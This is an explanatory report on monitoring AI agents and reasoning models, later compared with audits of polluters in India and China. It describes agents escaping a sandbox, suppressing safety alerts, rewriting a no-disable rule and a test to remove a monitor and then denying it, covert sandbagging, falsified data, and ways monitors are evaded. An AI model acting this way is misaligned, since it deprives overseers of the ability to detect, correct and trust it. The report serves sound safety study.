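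Each of these safeguards has a drawback. The researchers raised the detector's catch rate from 68% to 91% by accepting false alarms on 1% of truthful answers instead of 0.1%, and each false alarm uses up an expensive review. Learning from fixed pairs usually produces a less capable model. Strong regularisation limits how far a model can move from its starting point, and Cundy and Gleave note that developers of advanced reasoning models have been using less and less of it.

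The experiment was also simpler than real training. The raters followed a formula, every lie directly contradicted information in the conversation, and the detector judged the same kind of examples it had been trained on. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, and the results showed no clear trend with size. Cundy and Gleave give reasons why larger models could be either less or more likely to learn to evade the detector: detectors read their activations more accurately, but larger models can also learn to lie from fewer successful examples.

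Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of settings for monitors that read internal activations. Zhou and Tao report that the outcome depended on the combination of detector strength, regularisation and pressure to earn reward. With weak regularisation, hacking was common and often went undetected. Models behaved honestly when the regularisation and the penalty for detection were both high enough. Zhou and Tao used weak regularisation, so the large differences between their seeds may not occur in other settings.

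#### When the two rewards conflict

A reward for the reasoning only sometimes conflicts with the reward for the task. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), again according to Zhou and Tao, sort such pairs of rewards into three kinds: aligned, orthogonal (unrelated) and in conflict. In a programming task, for example, rewarding reasoning that works through unusual inputs should also help the program pass its tests, so the rewards are aligned. Rewarding reasoning in French instead of English probably has little to do with whether the program works, so those rewards are roughly orthogonal. The rewards conflict when the model can pass the tests by cheating and the developer penalises any reasoning that mentions cheating.

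In the last case, the model gets the most reward by cheating without mentioning it. Kaufmann and colleagues found that conflicting rewards can lead a model to stop discussing the unwanted behaviour while continuing to do it, including on the same collection of Python problems that Zhou and Tao used.

This suggests that developers should first try to remove the conflict by changing the task reward. If better tests reduced the task reward for both hacks in the invented example to 0.5, the honest solution would earn the most at every weight, including zero. OpenAI's researchers did much the same when they fixed the two bugs that their monitor had helped them find, but developers can fix only the shortcuts they have found.

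### Whether to keep monitors out of training

After its experiment, OpenAI advised developers of advanced reasoning models not to apply strong training pressure to the chain of thought. It argued that a model has no incentive to leave revealing text out of its reasoning if the reward does not depend on that text. Training then favours whatever reasoning helps the model complete the task, including a plan to cheat if the model is about to cheat. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that two of the company's large training runs did not materially reduce how much a monitor could learn from the reasoning, but warns that much larger runs might.

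In *Monitoring Monitorability*, the research behind that report, Guan, Wang and colleagues also tested what happens when the reward does depend on the reasoning. In one run, they rewarded a model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict, and monitors became much less able to tell what it was doing. In another, they penalised it for mentioning three topics, including reward hacking. Monitoring became slightly less effective in only one of 13 evaluations, the one that used impossible programming tasks. A narrow penalty may therefore do limited damage, although Guan and colleagues suspect that the effect was small because the topics seldom came up during training, and they did not repeat the experiment with other settings.

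The main cost of OpenAI's advice is that developers give up a penalty that does reduce cheating. Whether they should depends on what they do with the monitor's warnings, as these invented figures show:

| | No penalty in training | Penalty in training |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that cheat | 20% | 8% |
| Share of cheating that the monitor catches | 90% | 5% |
| Cheating caught | 18% | 0.4% |
| Cheating missed | 2% | 7.6% |

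Leaving the monitor out of training is worthwhile only if staff act on its warnings. The model trained without a penalty cheats 20% of the time, but it is the safer model if staff block every flagged attempt, because only 2% of its attempts then cheat and get through. If nobody acts on the warnings, the model trained with the penalty is better because it cheats only 8% of the time.

To act on a warning, staff have to find out why the model cheated and fix the task, whereas a penalty takes effect automatically. Unrestricted reasoning may also contain text a company would not want its customers to read. OpenAI suggests having a separate model summarise or clean up the reasoning before users see it, so the company doesn't have to train the original model to reason more politely.

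OpenAI acknowledges that light pressure on a model's reasoning can make the model both more capable and better behaved, but objects that a developer would find it hard to tell when the model had begun to obfuscate. This is a good reason for caution about training against the chain of thought, because a developer may have no comparable source of information. It applies less to a detector that the developer could do without. Cundy and Gleave consider training with a lie detector safest when the detector catches more than 90% of lies, the training method allows little exploration and the regularisation is strong. They also recommend keeping a second monitor out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the first.

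### Accidental and indirect pressure

Developers may train a model against a monitor without realising it. Cundy and Gleave point out that a company in effect puts a detector into the training just by showing its raters an alarm when an answer looks deceptive. The alarm changes the raters' choices, which become the reward.

OpenAI has also accidentally broken its own policy against letting the programs that set the reward see a model's chain of thought. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed in 2026 that this had happened during parts of the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI discovered the lapses with a new automated system. It found no clear loss in what monitors could learn from the models' reasoning, but said it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

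Anthropic made a similar mistake. A technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward during the training of three models, Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* by Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. Redwood adds that the error went unnoticed for a long time and that an earlier error had affected a smaller part of Opus 4.6's training.

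OpenAI gave Redwood Research a draft of its findings before publication. Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed with OpenAI and judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining doubt is about rare statements. If a model occasionally mentioned a harmful goal in its reasoning, and the grader marked it down only then, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal. Its reasoning could stay just as informative about everything else, and general tests could show no change. The reviewer tentatively estimated a 3% chance that the models had learned to suppress such statements.

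The scale of modern training makes this hard to rule out. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. OpenAI compared graders with and without access to the reasoning, but the comparison was coarse enough that it could have missed a difference in 1% of those scores, or 150 of every million attempts. The reviewer thought even that small fraction of OpenAI's training might exceed all the training in most published experiments on how quickly reasoning becomes uninformative. OpenAI also ran its own experiments, nearly all with more affected attempts than any of the released models, and found no substantial changes. But those experiments tested different properties of the reasoning, and rare admissions may respond to training at a different rate.

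Developers can also change a model's reasoning without grading it. Zhou and Tao report that Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) found that supervising only a model's outputs can lead to obfuscated reasoning, and that the effect can carry over to tasks outside the training. One possible explanation from OpenAI is that a model may reach well-rewarded answers more easily if it avoids lines of reasoning that tend to lead to badly rewarded ones. A developer who penalises only harmful answers could then see fewer signs of harm in the reasoning too, and be unable to tell whether the model has become safer or less open.

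Companies can't avoid this spillover by not grading the reasoning, because they have to reward models for their answers to train them at all. Redwood's reviewer thought that the spillover, or the practice of training new models on text written by older ones, could plausibly affect the reasoning more than the small amount of accidental grading had. The reviewer therefore warned activists and company staff against focusing too much on keeping the chain of thought out of the reward.

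## AI agents that recognise or disable their monitors

A model can escape a monitor even if nobody trained it to. To see why the cause matters, suppose the city starts reading the notes that the waste hauler's drivers make while planning their routes, and the notes get shorter over the next year. The drivers may be writing less because they know that inspectors read the notes, because they picked up the habit from a manager who liked brief notes, or because they now know the roads so well that they rarely need notes. The inspectors lose the same information in each case, but the drivers are responding to the monitoring only in the first.

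When an AI model reveals less in its chain of thought, or an AI agent switches off a monitoring program, the same explanations are possible:

- A response to being monitored. The model behaves differently when it has information that a monitor is present. Researchers can test for this by running the same task with and without that information.
- A trait left by training. Earlier rewards favoured a habit that persists whether or not anyone is watching now. Comparing versions of the model from different stages of training can reveal when the habit appeared.
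- A side effect of greater capability. The change would have appeared even if nobody had ever monitored the model. This is the hardest explanation to isolate, because the same training that makes a model more capable also shapes its habits.

Hiding the monitor might help when a model changes its behaviour because it is being monitored, but it would not help when a model no longer needs to write its reasoning down.

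### OpenAI's layers of monitoring

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep them off the internet, and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had no monitors for this kind of misbehaviour running in those tests, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a report on the much larger monitoring system that the company described on October 29. Activity passes through up to five stages:

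1. Activation probes scan the model's internal calculations. OpenAI set them to catch as much as possible, at the price of many false alarms.
2. A reviewing model reads the agent's recent conversation, its chain of thought and its use of tools. It receives whatever the probes flag, plus a random 5% of what they don't.
3. An investigating agent reconstructs events from the agent's full history and can run code in isolation to check the evidence.
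4. For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the agent's transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.
5. Staff examine the most urgent alerts and can stop the work.

OpenAI sends activity from its most advanced models' training runs, and from employees' use of its coding agent Codex, directly to the reviewing model without screening it with the probes first. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the reviewing model checks this activity at the end of each turn and OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

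The random 5% sample addresses a weakness of Anthropic's two-stage filter, whose second stage never receives what the probe lets through. OpenAI can use the sample to estimate how many violations its probes miss. If the reviewing model finds four violations in the sample, all the unflagged traffic probably contained about 80, plus any the reviewer missed. The sample is much less useful for stopping a particular violation, because one that the probes miss has a 95% chance of going unread. A new kind of misconduct would have to occur about 60 times before the sample had a 95% chance of including at least one instance.

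Detection helps only if someone acts on it in time. In August, OpenAI expected its staff to pause the activity behind a serious alert if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The monitoring increased the monitored models' use of computing power by an estimated 20%. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese news site IT之家, reports that OpenAI has also built a control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so each research team doesn't have to build its own.

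#### Replaying the Hugging Face incident

To test the new system, OpenAI ran it on the recorded activity from July. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems.

This is encouraging, but a replay is an easy test. OpenAI expanded the monitoring after studying the incident, so it already knew something about what the monitors needed to find. Recorded agents also can't change their behaviour in response to a monitor. Diario TI points out that OpenAI did the reconstruction itself and that no independent validation has appeared. Outside reviewers have also found gaps in the monitoring's coverage.

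An incident in September is better evidence because the monitoring system was running at the time. A model in training used a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. But one success can't establish a detection rate, because nobody can count the incidents the system missed.

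### How far models can control their reasoning

The reviewing model relies heavily on the agent's chain of thought. This evidence is more trustworthy if the agent has little control over its own reasoning, because it is then less able to tailor that reasoning to the reviewer.

CoT-Control, a set of tests published in March 2026, measures how well models can control their chains of thought. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks pairs a problem from an established benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to write only in lower case or to avoid certain words. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction. Longer reasoning is harder to control, so a fair comparison between models requires chains of similar length.

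OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied its most advanced release in September, reports a sharp rise. The figures are for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or pieces of words):

| Model | Chains of thought that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The increase appeared in all three question sets and for all eight types of instruction. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also found a rise in its own test, from 48% for Sol to 93% for Astra. It confirmed that control weakens considerably as reasoning gets longer.

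These scores measure a model's ability to control its reasoning, not its tendency to hide anything. A model can follow an instruction to reason in lower case and still reveal a plan to cheat. But a model that could not control its reasoning at all could not conceal a plan either, so a low score offers some reassurance, which OpenAI has largely lost with Astra.

#### Reasoning that the model no longer needs to write

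OpenAI has not established why control increased. It is fairly confident that no significant part of the training graded the chain of thought directly, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture did not cause the increase. Unlike in earlier models, control increased markedly during reinforcement learning. It rose together with Astra's ability to complete tasks without writing any reasoning.

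AI models have become much better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute tested this with competition mathematics problems. It estimated that Sol could solve half of the problems that take a person 3.6 minutes, and Astra half of those that take 30.9 minutes, but warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

The correlation suggests that this behaviour is plausibly a side effect of capability, since a model that can solve a problem without written reasoning can write whatever the instructions ask for there. But the correlation doesn't rule out that training produced the behaviour, because reinforcement learning improved Astra's problem-solving and changed its reasoning at the same time. Rewards for good answers can also affect the reasoning even when no grader reads it.

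Astra's reasoning reveals less even when Astra isn't told to hide anything. OpenAI tested whether a second model could infer what Astra had done from its chain of thought alone. This monitor did worse than with Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote shorter chains that left out the relevant evidence, and sometimes wrote almost nothing. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared sufficiently long chains of equal length, which again fits a model that needs fewer written steps. The gap remained in two tests. In one, on health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

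Monitors that read only the models' actions and answers did better with Astra than with Sol, but this is only partly reassuring. In one test that told both models to leak confidential figures, the monitor caught Astra more often because Astra hid the figures less skilfully.

#### Fewer warnings from a less informative record

The change also complicates OpenAI's main evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol. The company took 54,218 tasks from its employees' past use of Codex and had each model continue them in a simulated workspace. Its monitor flagged serious misconduct 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra, a reduction of 53%.

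OpenAI judged misconduct from the models' reasoning, so a model whose reasoning reveals less may be flagged less often for the same conduct. If the monitor raised no false alarms and caught 90% of Sol's serious violations but only 60% of Astra's, the true totals would be about 81 for Sol and 57 for Astra, a reduction of 30%. The improvement would disappear only if the monitor caught Astra's violations at less than half the rate it caught Sol's. Some of the improvement is probably real, because that would be a large difference and Astra also did better in several tests that graded its actions directly.

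Companies may struggle to reverse the trend on their own. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Tomek Korbak, of OpenAI's technical staff, as saying that chain-of-thought monitoring currently has no good substitute. His colleague Micah Carroll called for shared limits on the loss of monitorability, to avoid a race to the bottom. A company that held back a capable model only because it was harder to monitor would lose ground to competitors that released theirs.

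### Telling a model about its monitor

None of these findings shows that Astra responds to being monitored. OpenAI tested that separately, in an experiment that changed only the model's instructions.

The researchers told Astra to attack a decoy, a planted service that a well-behaved model should leave alone. They had to do this because Astra rarely attacked it unprompted. A monitor read Astra's reasoning but not its actions. The monitor caught every successful attack when the instructions did not mention it, but substantially fewer when they said that a monitor was reading the reasoning. Astra then wrote much less reasoning, and none at all before some successful attacks. An explicit instruction to avoid detection lowered the catch rate further. A monitor that could also read Astra's actions caught every attack.

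The comparison is good evidence that Astra was responding to being monitored, because a side effect of capability would have appeared with or without the added sentence. The kind of response is less clear. The sentence also told Astra what the monitor could not see, and a model trained to infer what people want might have taken this as a hint. Astra was already following an order to misbehave, so the experiment doesn't show what it would do to protect misconduct of its own.

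In another experiment, OpenAI told Astra to answer questions badly on purpose. Also telling the model that a monitor was reading its reasoning made no clear difference to how often the monitor caught it.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring. Such tests measure the most a model could do, and developers also need to find out how often it would evade monitoring unprompted. But developers who find that a model can evade its monitors have less reason to be reassured when those monitors find nothing.

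### Monitors with the same weaknesses as the agent

A language model that reviews an agent's work reads the agent's own account of what it is doing, and may accept claims that a sceptical person would question.

In another set of tests, OpenAI gave models a normal coding task and a secret instruction to sabotage the company's safeguards, all in an isolated copy of its systems. Astra often escaped a monitor that saw only its reasoning, but almost never escaped a specialised monitor that saw everything and was set to flag anything doubtful. The production system also assigns each alert a priority, and Astra sometimes avoided the highest one, the only one that immediately pages the security team. In one of the rare cases the specialised monitor missed, Astra had described the forbidden step as a legitimate part of the job.

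Reading a model's reasoning is still usually worthwhile. When OpenAI did not push the models to evade monitoring, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions, as in the company's 2025 experiment. The reasoning helps when a model openly writes that it is going to cheat, but it can mislead a monitor when the model writes, sincerely or not, that what it is doing is allowed.

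Adding a second monitor helps most if it fails on different cases from the first. Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of violations and either can raise the alarm. If their failures are unrelated, together they miss only 4%. If an agent's justifications get the same violations past both, together they still miss 20%. Network logs therefore usefully complement a reviewing model, because they record what an agent connected to and contain none of its explanations.

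### Two agents that weakened monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which agents doing ordinary engineering work weakened the company's monitoring without being told to. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* dates them to October 3 and 6. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) gives the fullest account.

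On October 3, a researcher asked an agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol to build test tasks from employees' feedback on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and told it not to post messages there. When a monitoring step stalled, the agent considered whether this rule also covered automatic safety alerts and at first concluded that it did not. A subagent, a second agent handling part of the work, agreed and warned against silencing the alerts. The first agent then reversed its decision and had the subagent suppress them. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no person received an alert. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

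On October 6, an employee asked an agent based on GPT-6 Astra to copy part of a system from existing reference code. Another agent had told Astra never to disable the monitor. When Astra passed the work to a subagent, Astra weakened this rule to say that monitoring should be "as appropriate" to the reference code. Both agents then treated the weaker wording as permission to leave the monitor out. They also replaced an automatic test that required monitoring with one that required monitoring to be absent. Astra reported that the work was finished without mentioning the monitor. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, Astra said no.

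OpenAI's monitoring gave neither incident the highest priority, and nothing automatically stopped either agent. The company also acknowledged several other cases in which an agent that was itself still monitored had launched a new deployment with monitoring turned off.

#### Misunderstanding or evasion

OpenAI says it does not yet have a satisfying explanation, but it is considering two possibilities. The models may not understand why monitoring matters, and so treat a monitor like any other component that gets in the way of a task. Or they may tend to evade this kind of monitoring in particular.

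The deterrence condition gives some support to the explanation that the agents misunderstood their instructions, because an agent gains from removing a monitor if it has misconduct to hide, and neither agent seems to have had any. The October 3 agent was also following a rule it had been given, although it read the rule far too broadly. OpenAI's later summary accurately stated that the agent had interpreted the ban on Slack messages as applying to monitoring notifications, but left out that the agent had first concluded the opposite and that its subagent had warned it.

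The false denial on October 6 is harder to explain as a misunderstanding of the instructions. But it doesn't prove evasion, because models also misreport work that has nothing to do with monitors. In tests selected to provoke such behaviour, both Sol and Astra sometimes claimed to have completed or checked work they had not, though Astra did so about a quarter as often. A general tendency to report success, learned in training, could explain the denial.

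To separate the explanations, OpenAI plans to build paired evaluations, examine the models' internal activations, and rerun the agents from the same point to see how often they make the same choice. In one pair, the obstacle might be a safety monitor in one version of a task and an ordinary logging program in the other. If agents removed each in 10% of runs, carelessness would account for both. A rate of 30% for the monitor and 10% for the logging program would mean that something about monitoring itself was affecting them.

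The incidents also show the limits of tests before release. OpenAI had run a test in which a second program, Auto-Review, refused to let an agent carry out a command. Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI warned at the time that this result did not establish that Astra would respect every restriction. A month later, Astra removed a monitor. Unlike in the test, no program had refused to let it act, and the only restriction was a rule that Astra had reworded.

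#### Taking the controls away from the agent

These agents could turn off their monitoring because it was part of the code they were editing, much as a police officer can stop a body camera from recording. The most direct remedy is to move the monitoring somewhere the agents cannot edit it, whatever their reasons for removing it.

OpenAI has updated Auto-Review to detect and block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a documented argument that monitoring is adequate for each category of work, and to automatically shut down work that doesn't meet this requirement. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports a related recommendation from September, to store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them. Auto-Review is the weakest of these measures because it is another model that has to recognise what the agent is doing, whereas a program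 that refuses to run unmonitored deployments doesn't need to interpret the agent's reasons.

### Underperforming without leaving a trace

Removing a monitor changes the code, and an investigator can find the change later. An agent that deliberately does a job badly, which researchers call sandbagging, may leave no evidence, because a wrong answer looks the same whether the model could not do better or chose not to. Sandbagging matters most in tests of dangerous abilities and in safety research, where a poor result can lead people to the wrong conclusion.

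OpenAI tested whether its monitors could detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. It instructed two models, Astra and Sol, to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, and the accuracy of both fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a monitor designed to look for sandbagging in their reasoning still caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors, but fewer than 11% of Astra's. The monitor caught none of Astra's deliberate errors on a set of coding tasks.

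Even when the models were not told to hide, the production monitor's first layer flagged almost none of either model's deliberate errors on the multiple-choice questions and fewer than half of Astra's on the coding tasks. When OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, the layer flagged only 2.1% of its deliberate errors on the coding tasks. OpenAI concluded that it probably would not catch covert sandbagging reliably. It has separately reported covert underperformance on safety tasks that its monitors did not flag.

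These experiments show that Astra can underperform covertly on request, but they do not show how often it does so unasked. The UK AI Security Institute found no sabotage when it had Astra assist with simulated AI safety research without prompting it to misbehave.

Astra apparently can't hide complicated reasoning inside text about something else. OpenAI asked it to secretly solve difficult mathematics problems while it worked on a programming task, using problems it could solve only by writing out its reasoning. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor that read everything always detected this. A plan that requires long written reasoning should therefore still be visible, but choosing a wrong answer to a familiar question requires very little written reasoning. This protection will weaken if models continue to do more without writing out their reasoning.

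### Models that recognise a test

Before release, developers can learn how a model behaves only by testing it, and the results are a poor guide to its later behaviour if it acts differently in tests. Volkswagen's cars behaved differently in emissions tests because engineers had programmed them to. A language model may recognise a test from an implausible file or an obstacle that looks planted.

A model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, use the broader term metagaming for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task. This reasoning is harmless unless a model acts on it, in which case good behaviour in a test may be weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

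In the simulation based on employees' coding tasks, OpenAI found signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of Astra's runs, compared with 2.8% of Sol's and 0.76% of the original conversations. When the company excluded every task in which either model had shown such signs, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Awareness that the models expressed therefore does not explain Astra's better result, but unexpressed awareness still could, because Astra writes down less than Sol does.

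Apollo Research found much higher rates in its own tests, designed to give models opportunities to deceive. Astra mentioned being tested in 50.6% of samples at its highest reasoning setting. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction, because Astra showed so much awareness of being tested and Apollo had only three days to test it.

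Agents' ability to recognise tests is partly a side effect of capability. OpenAI notes that better models are better at spotting inconsistencies, so a test that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. Training may contribute too, since OpenAI observed that reasoning about grading and monitoring increased slightly during Astra's training.

#### Better behaviour in real use than in tests

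In a study that OpenAI described in late 2026, models that reasoned a lot about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This is the opposite of the expected effect, seen in hospital staff, who behaved better during inspections. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for ranking models, although the results did not accurately show how each model behaved in real use.

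OpenAI's experiments suggest that the gap between a model's behaviour in tests and at work depends partly on how it interprets the purpose of a test. An agent that receives a message denying it access to a file may stop and ask if it treats the message as a real restriction, but may look for a way around it if it treats the situation as a puzzle that measures persistence. In the second case, the agent misbehaves because it treats the situation as having no real consequences, so its test result makes it look worse than it would be at work.

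The UK AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where internet access seemed to be available by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the institute made it more explicit that the internet was off limits, Astra did so in 2 of 500. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. The attacks would be much weaker evidence of danger if Astra made them only when it had correctly concluded that the environment was simulated.

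A model can also mistake a real environment for a simulation. The institute notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had stated that parts of a real environment were simulated before exceeding what they were allowed to do. Misbehaving only in simulations is therefore safe only if the model can reliably tell them from real environments.

Developers can reduce the problem by making tests more realistic. OpenAI builds its simulation from real conversations and measured its realism by having a judge model pick the real run from pairs of real and simulated runs. The judge picked Astra's simulated run as the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. The simulation was therefore fairly convincing to this judge, but a more capable model might detect differences that this one missed.

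## When monitoring improves conduct instead of moving the misconduct

A principal can be confident that monitoring has improved conduct only if an independent check confirms it. Olken used core samples from Indonesian roads as such a check and found that theft had fallen. Researchers have since confirmed gains in a few other programmes. These programmes differed from the failures mainly in whom the monitor answered to and whether anyone kept acting on its reports.

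### Auditors chosen by the plants they audit

Since a court order in 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to commission a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution in the plant's air and waste water, and sends a report to the state's pollution board. Under the original scheme, each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

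An auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client. The board could strike off auditors for false reports, but it considered the reports too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a full set of readings at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore cannot have taken all the readings they reported.

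Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the board. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly placed about half of them under a reformed scheme for two years. It made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
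- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the readings.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically within two weeks.
- In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings came closest to these re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per plant, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The colleges also re-checked some plants under the old scheme without warning the auditors. In that group, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the re-checks showed that 59% did. Auditors usually reported a reading slightly under the limit, which made the plant look compliant without looking suspiciously clean.

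| Particle readings at 75% to 100% of the limit | Old scheme | Reformed scheme |
|---|---|---|
| In auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| In re-checks | 19% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, 29% of auditors' readings under the old scheme falsely showed compliance, and the reform cut that share by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both schemes at once reported more violations at the plants under the reformed scheme, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from more honest firms joining. The improvement was incomplete, since auditors under the reformed scheme still reported far more readings just below the limit than the re-checks found.

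#### From honest reports to cleaner plants

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, including those that had never filed a report. This mattered because roughly 30% of plants filed no report in a given year, and the dirtiest had the most reason to avoid filing. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower under the reformed scheme. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. Plants discharged as much waste water as before, so they had not simply diluted it.

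The average reduction depends heavily on a few very dirty plants. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They consider those readings genuine because those plants had a history of violations. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

The board's penalties help explain this pattern. Closure warnings and orders to cut off a plant's electricity made up less than 10% of the board's responses to readings below 1.5 times the limit, but more than 70% of its responses to readings above ten times the limit. An honest report therefore raised the expected penalty a lot for the worst polluters and very little for a plant slightly over the limit.

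The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not determine how much each contributed. The changes probably depended on one another. A plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody re-checked the readings, and an auditor who faced re-checks would still profit from a reputation for leniency if plants did the hiring. The accuracy bonus seems to have had some effect of its own, since auditors under the reformed scheme reported sharply higher pollution when the bonus began.

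Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that Gujarat later changed its scheme to reduce the conflict of interest. India's national rules on environmental audits, issued in 2025, provide for random assignment of auditors and bar them from accepting gifts or having financial ties to the projects they audit, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But the rules leave auditors' payment to later guidelines, and Mongabay-India reports that companies may still hire auditors for their own compliance checks. Almost half the posts at state pollution boards were vacant in March 2025, so a board that receives an honest report may not have the staff to act on it.

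### Air monitors that report directly to Beijing

Gujarat's plants paid the people who measured their pollution, whereas China's city governments measured their own. Their environmental bureaus collected readings from local air monitors and sent them to the central government, which considered pollution when deciding whom to promote. A bureau could leave out the worst hours or report a lower number.

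From 2012, the central government connected the monitors to a system that sends it the readings in real time and compares nearby stations for inconsistencies. The instruments that measure larger particles (PM10) stayed the same. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared readings just before and just after the switch at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported PM10 rose by 35%, and the increase lasted.

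Satellite readings showed no such jump, so the air had not suddenly become dirtier. An earlier version of the research found statistically significant underreporting in 33 of the 74 cities it examined individually. Greenstone and colleagues also found that underreporting was more common in poorer and more polluted cities, where officials presumably had more to hide.

Under the new audit system in Gujarat, auditors reported more pollution while the plants were actually emitting less. Anyone who judged the system by those reports alone would have concluded that it had made pollution worse. A rise in recorded violations is therefore a poor reason to abandon a new monitor, especially in its first months.

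More accurate readings can help people even before anyone pollutes less. Online searches for anti-pollution masks roughly tripled after the switch, and searches for air filters rose by 17% to 20%. The government also publicised air pollution more at the time, so accurate readings may not explain all of the increase in searches.

#### Whether the air improved

In 2015, China's central government installed 552 air pollution monitors in smaller cities that previously had none. It set the number for each city by population and area, so similar cities on either side of a cutoff received different numbers. *Informed Enforcement* (Axbard and Deng, 2020) used these differences to find that each additional monitor led a city to take about 20% more enforcement action against polluters. Each additional monitor also reduced pollution by about 3%, based on satellite measurements that local officials could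 not influence.

Axbard and Deng measured pollution across each whole city. Officials concentrated on firms near the monitors, so pollution could have fallen there while rising elsewhere in the city. *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* found that pollution near automated monitors fell by 3.2% relative to areas farther away. This could mean that the monitored areas became cleaner, the other areas became dirtier, or both. Axbard and Deng's citywide figure includes any pollution that moved within the city, so it is better evidence of a net reduction.

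#### Cities that hired their own monitors

Officials still tampered with the automated instruments. Some sprayed water near the sensors, and officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton or gauze into them. In 2016 the central government therefore handed the stations to six private firms, which it chose and paid itself. Axbard and Deng found that after the handover, readings matched the satellite data more closely and each additional monitor had a larger effect on enforcement and pollution.

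But the cities found another way to influence the firms. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that, after the handover, the probability that a city had awarded other public contracts to the firm running its air monitors rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. After a city signed such a contract, reported pollution fell but satellite readings did not. Officials also took less action against polluters near the monitors.

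Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that collusion cancelled 65% to 130% of the reform's benefit in the cities that awarded these contracts. The increase in contracts came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion, which suggests that they wanted better readings and not just a familiar supplier.

The central government had adopted central payment, one of Gujarat's main reforms, but a monitor is not independent if those it monitors can reward it in other ways. Barring the firms from other contracts in the cities they monitor would remove that reward, although Fisman and colleagues speculate that it might have discouraged firms from bidding to run the monitors. The Gujarat experiment lasted only two years, and its researchers warned that the people doing the re-checks might eventually collude with auditors.

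### Teachers and nurses in one Indian district

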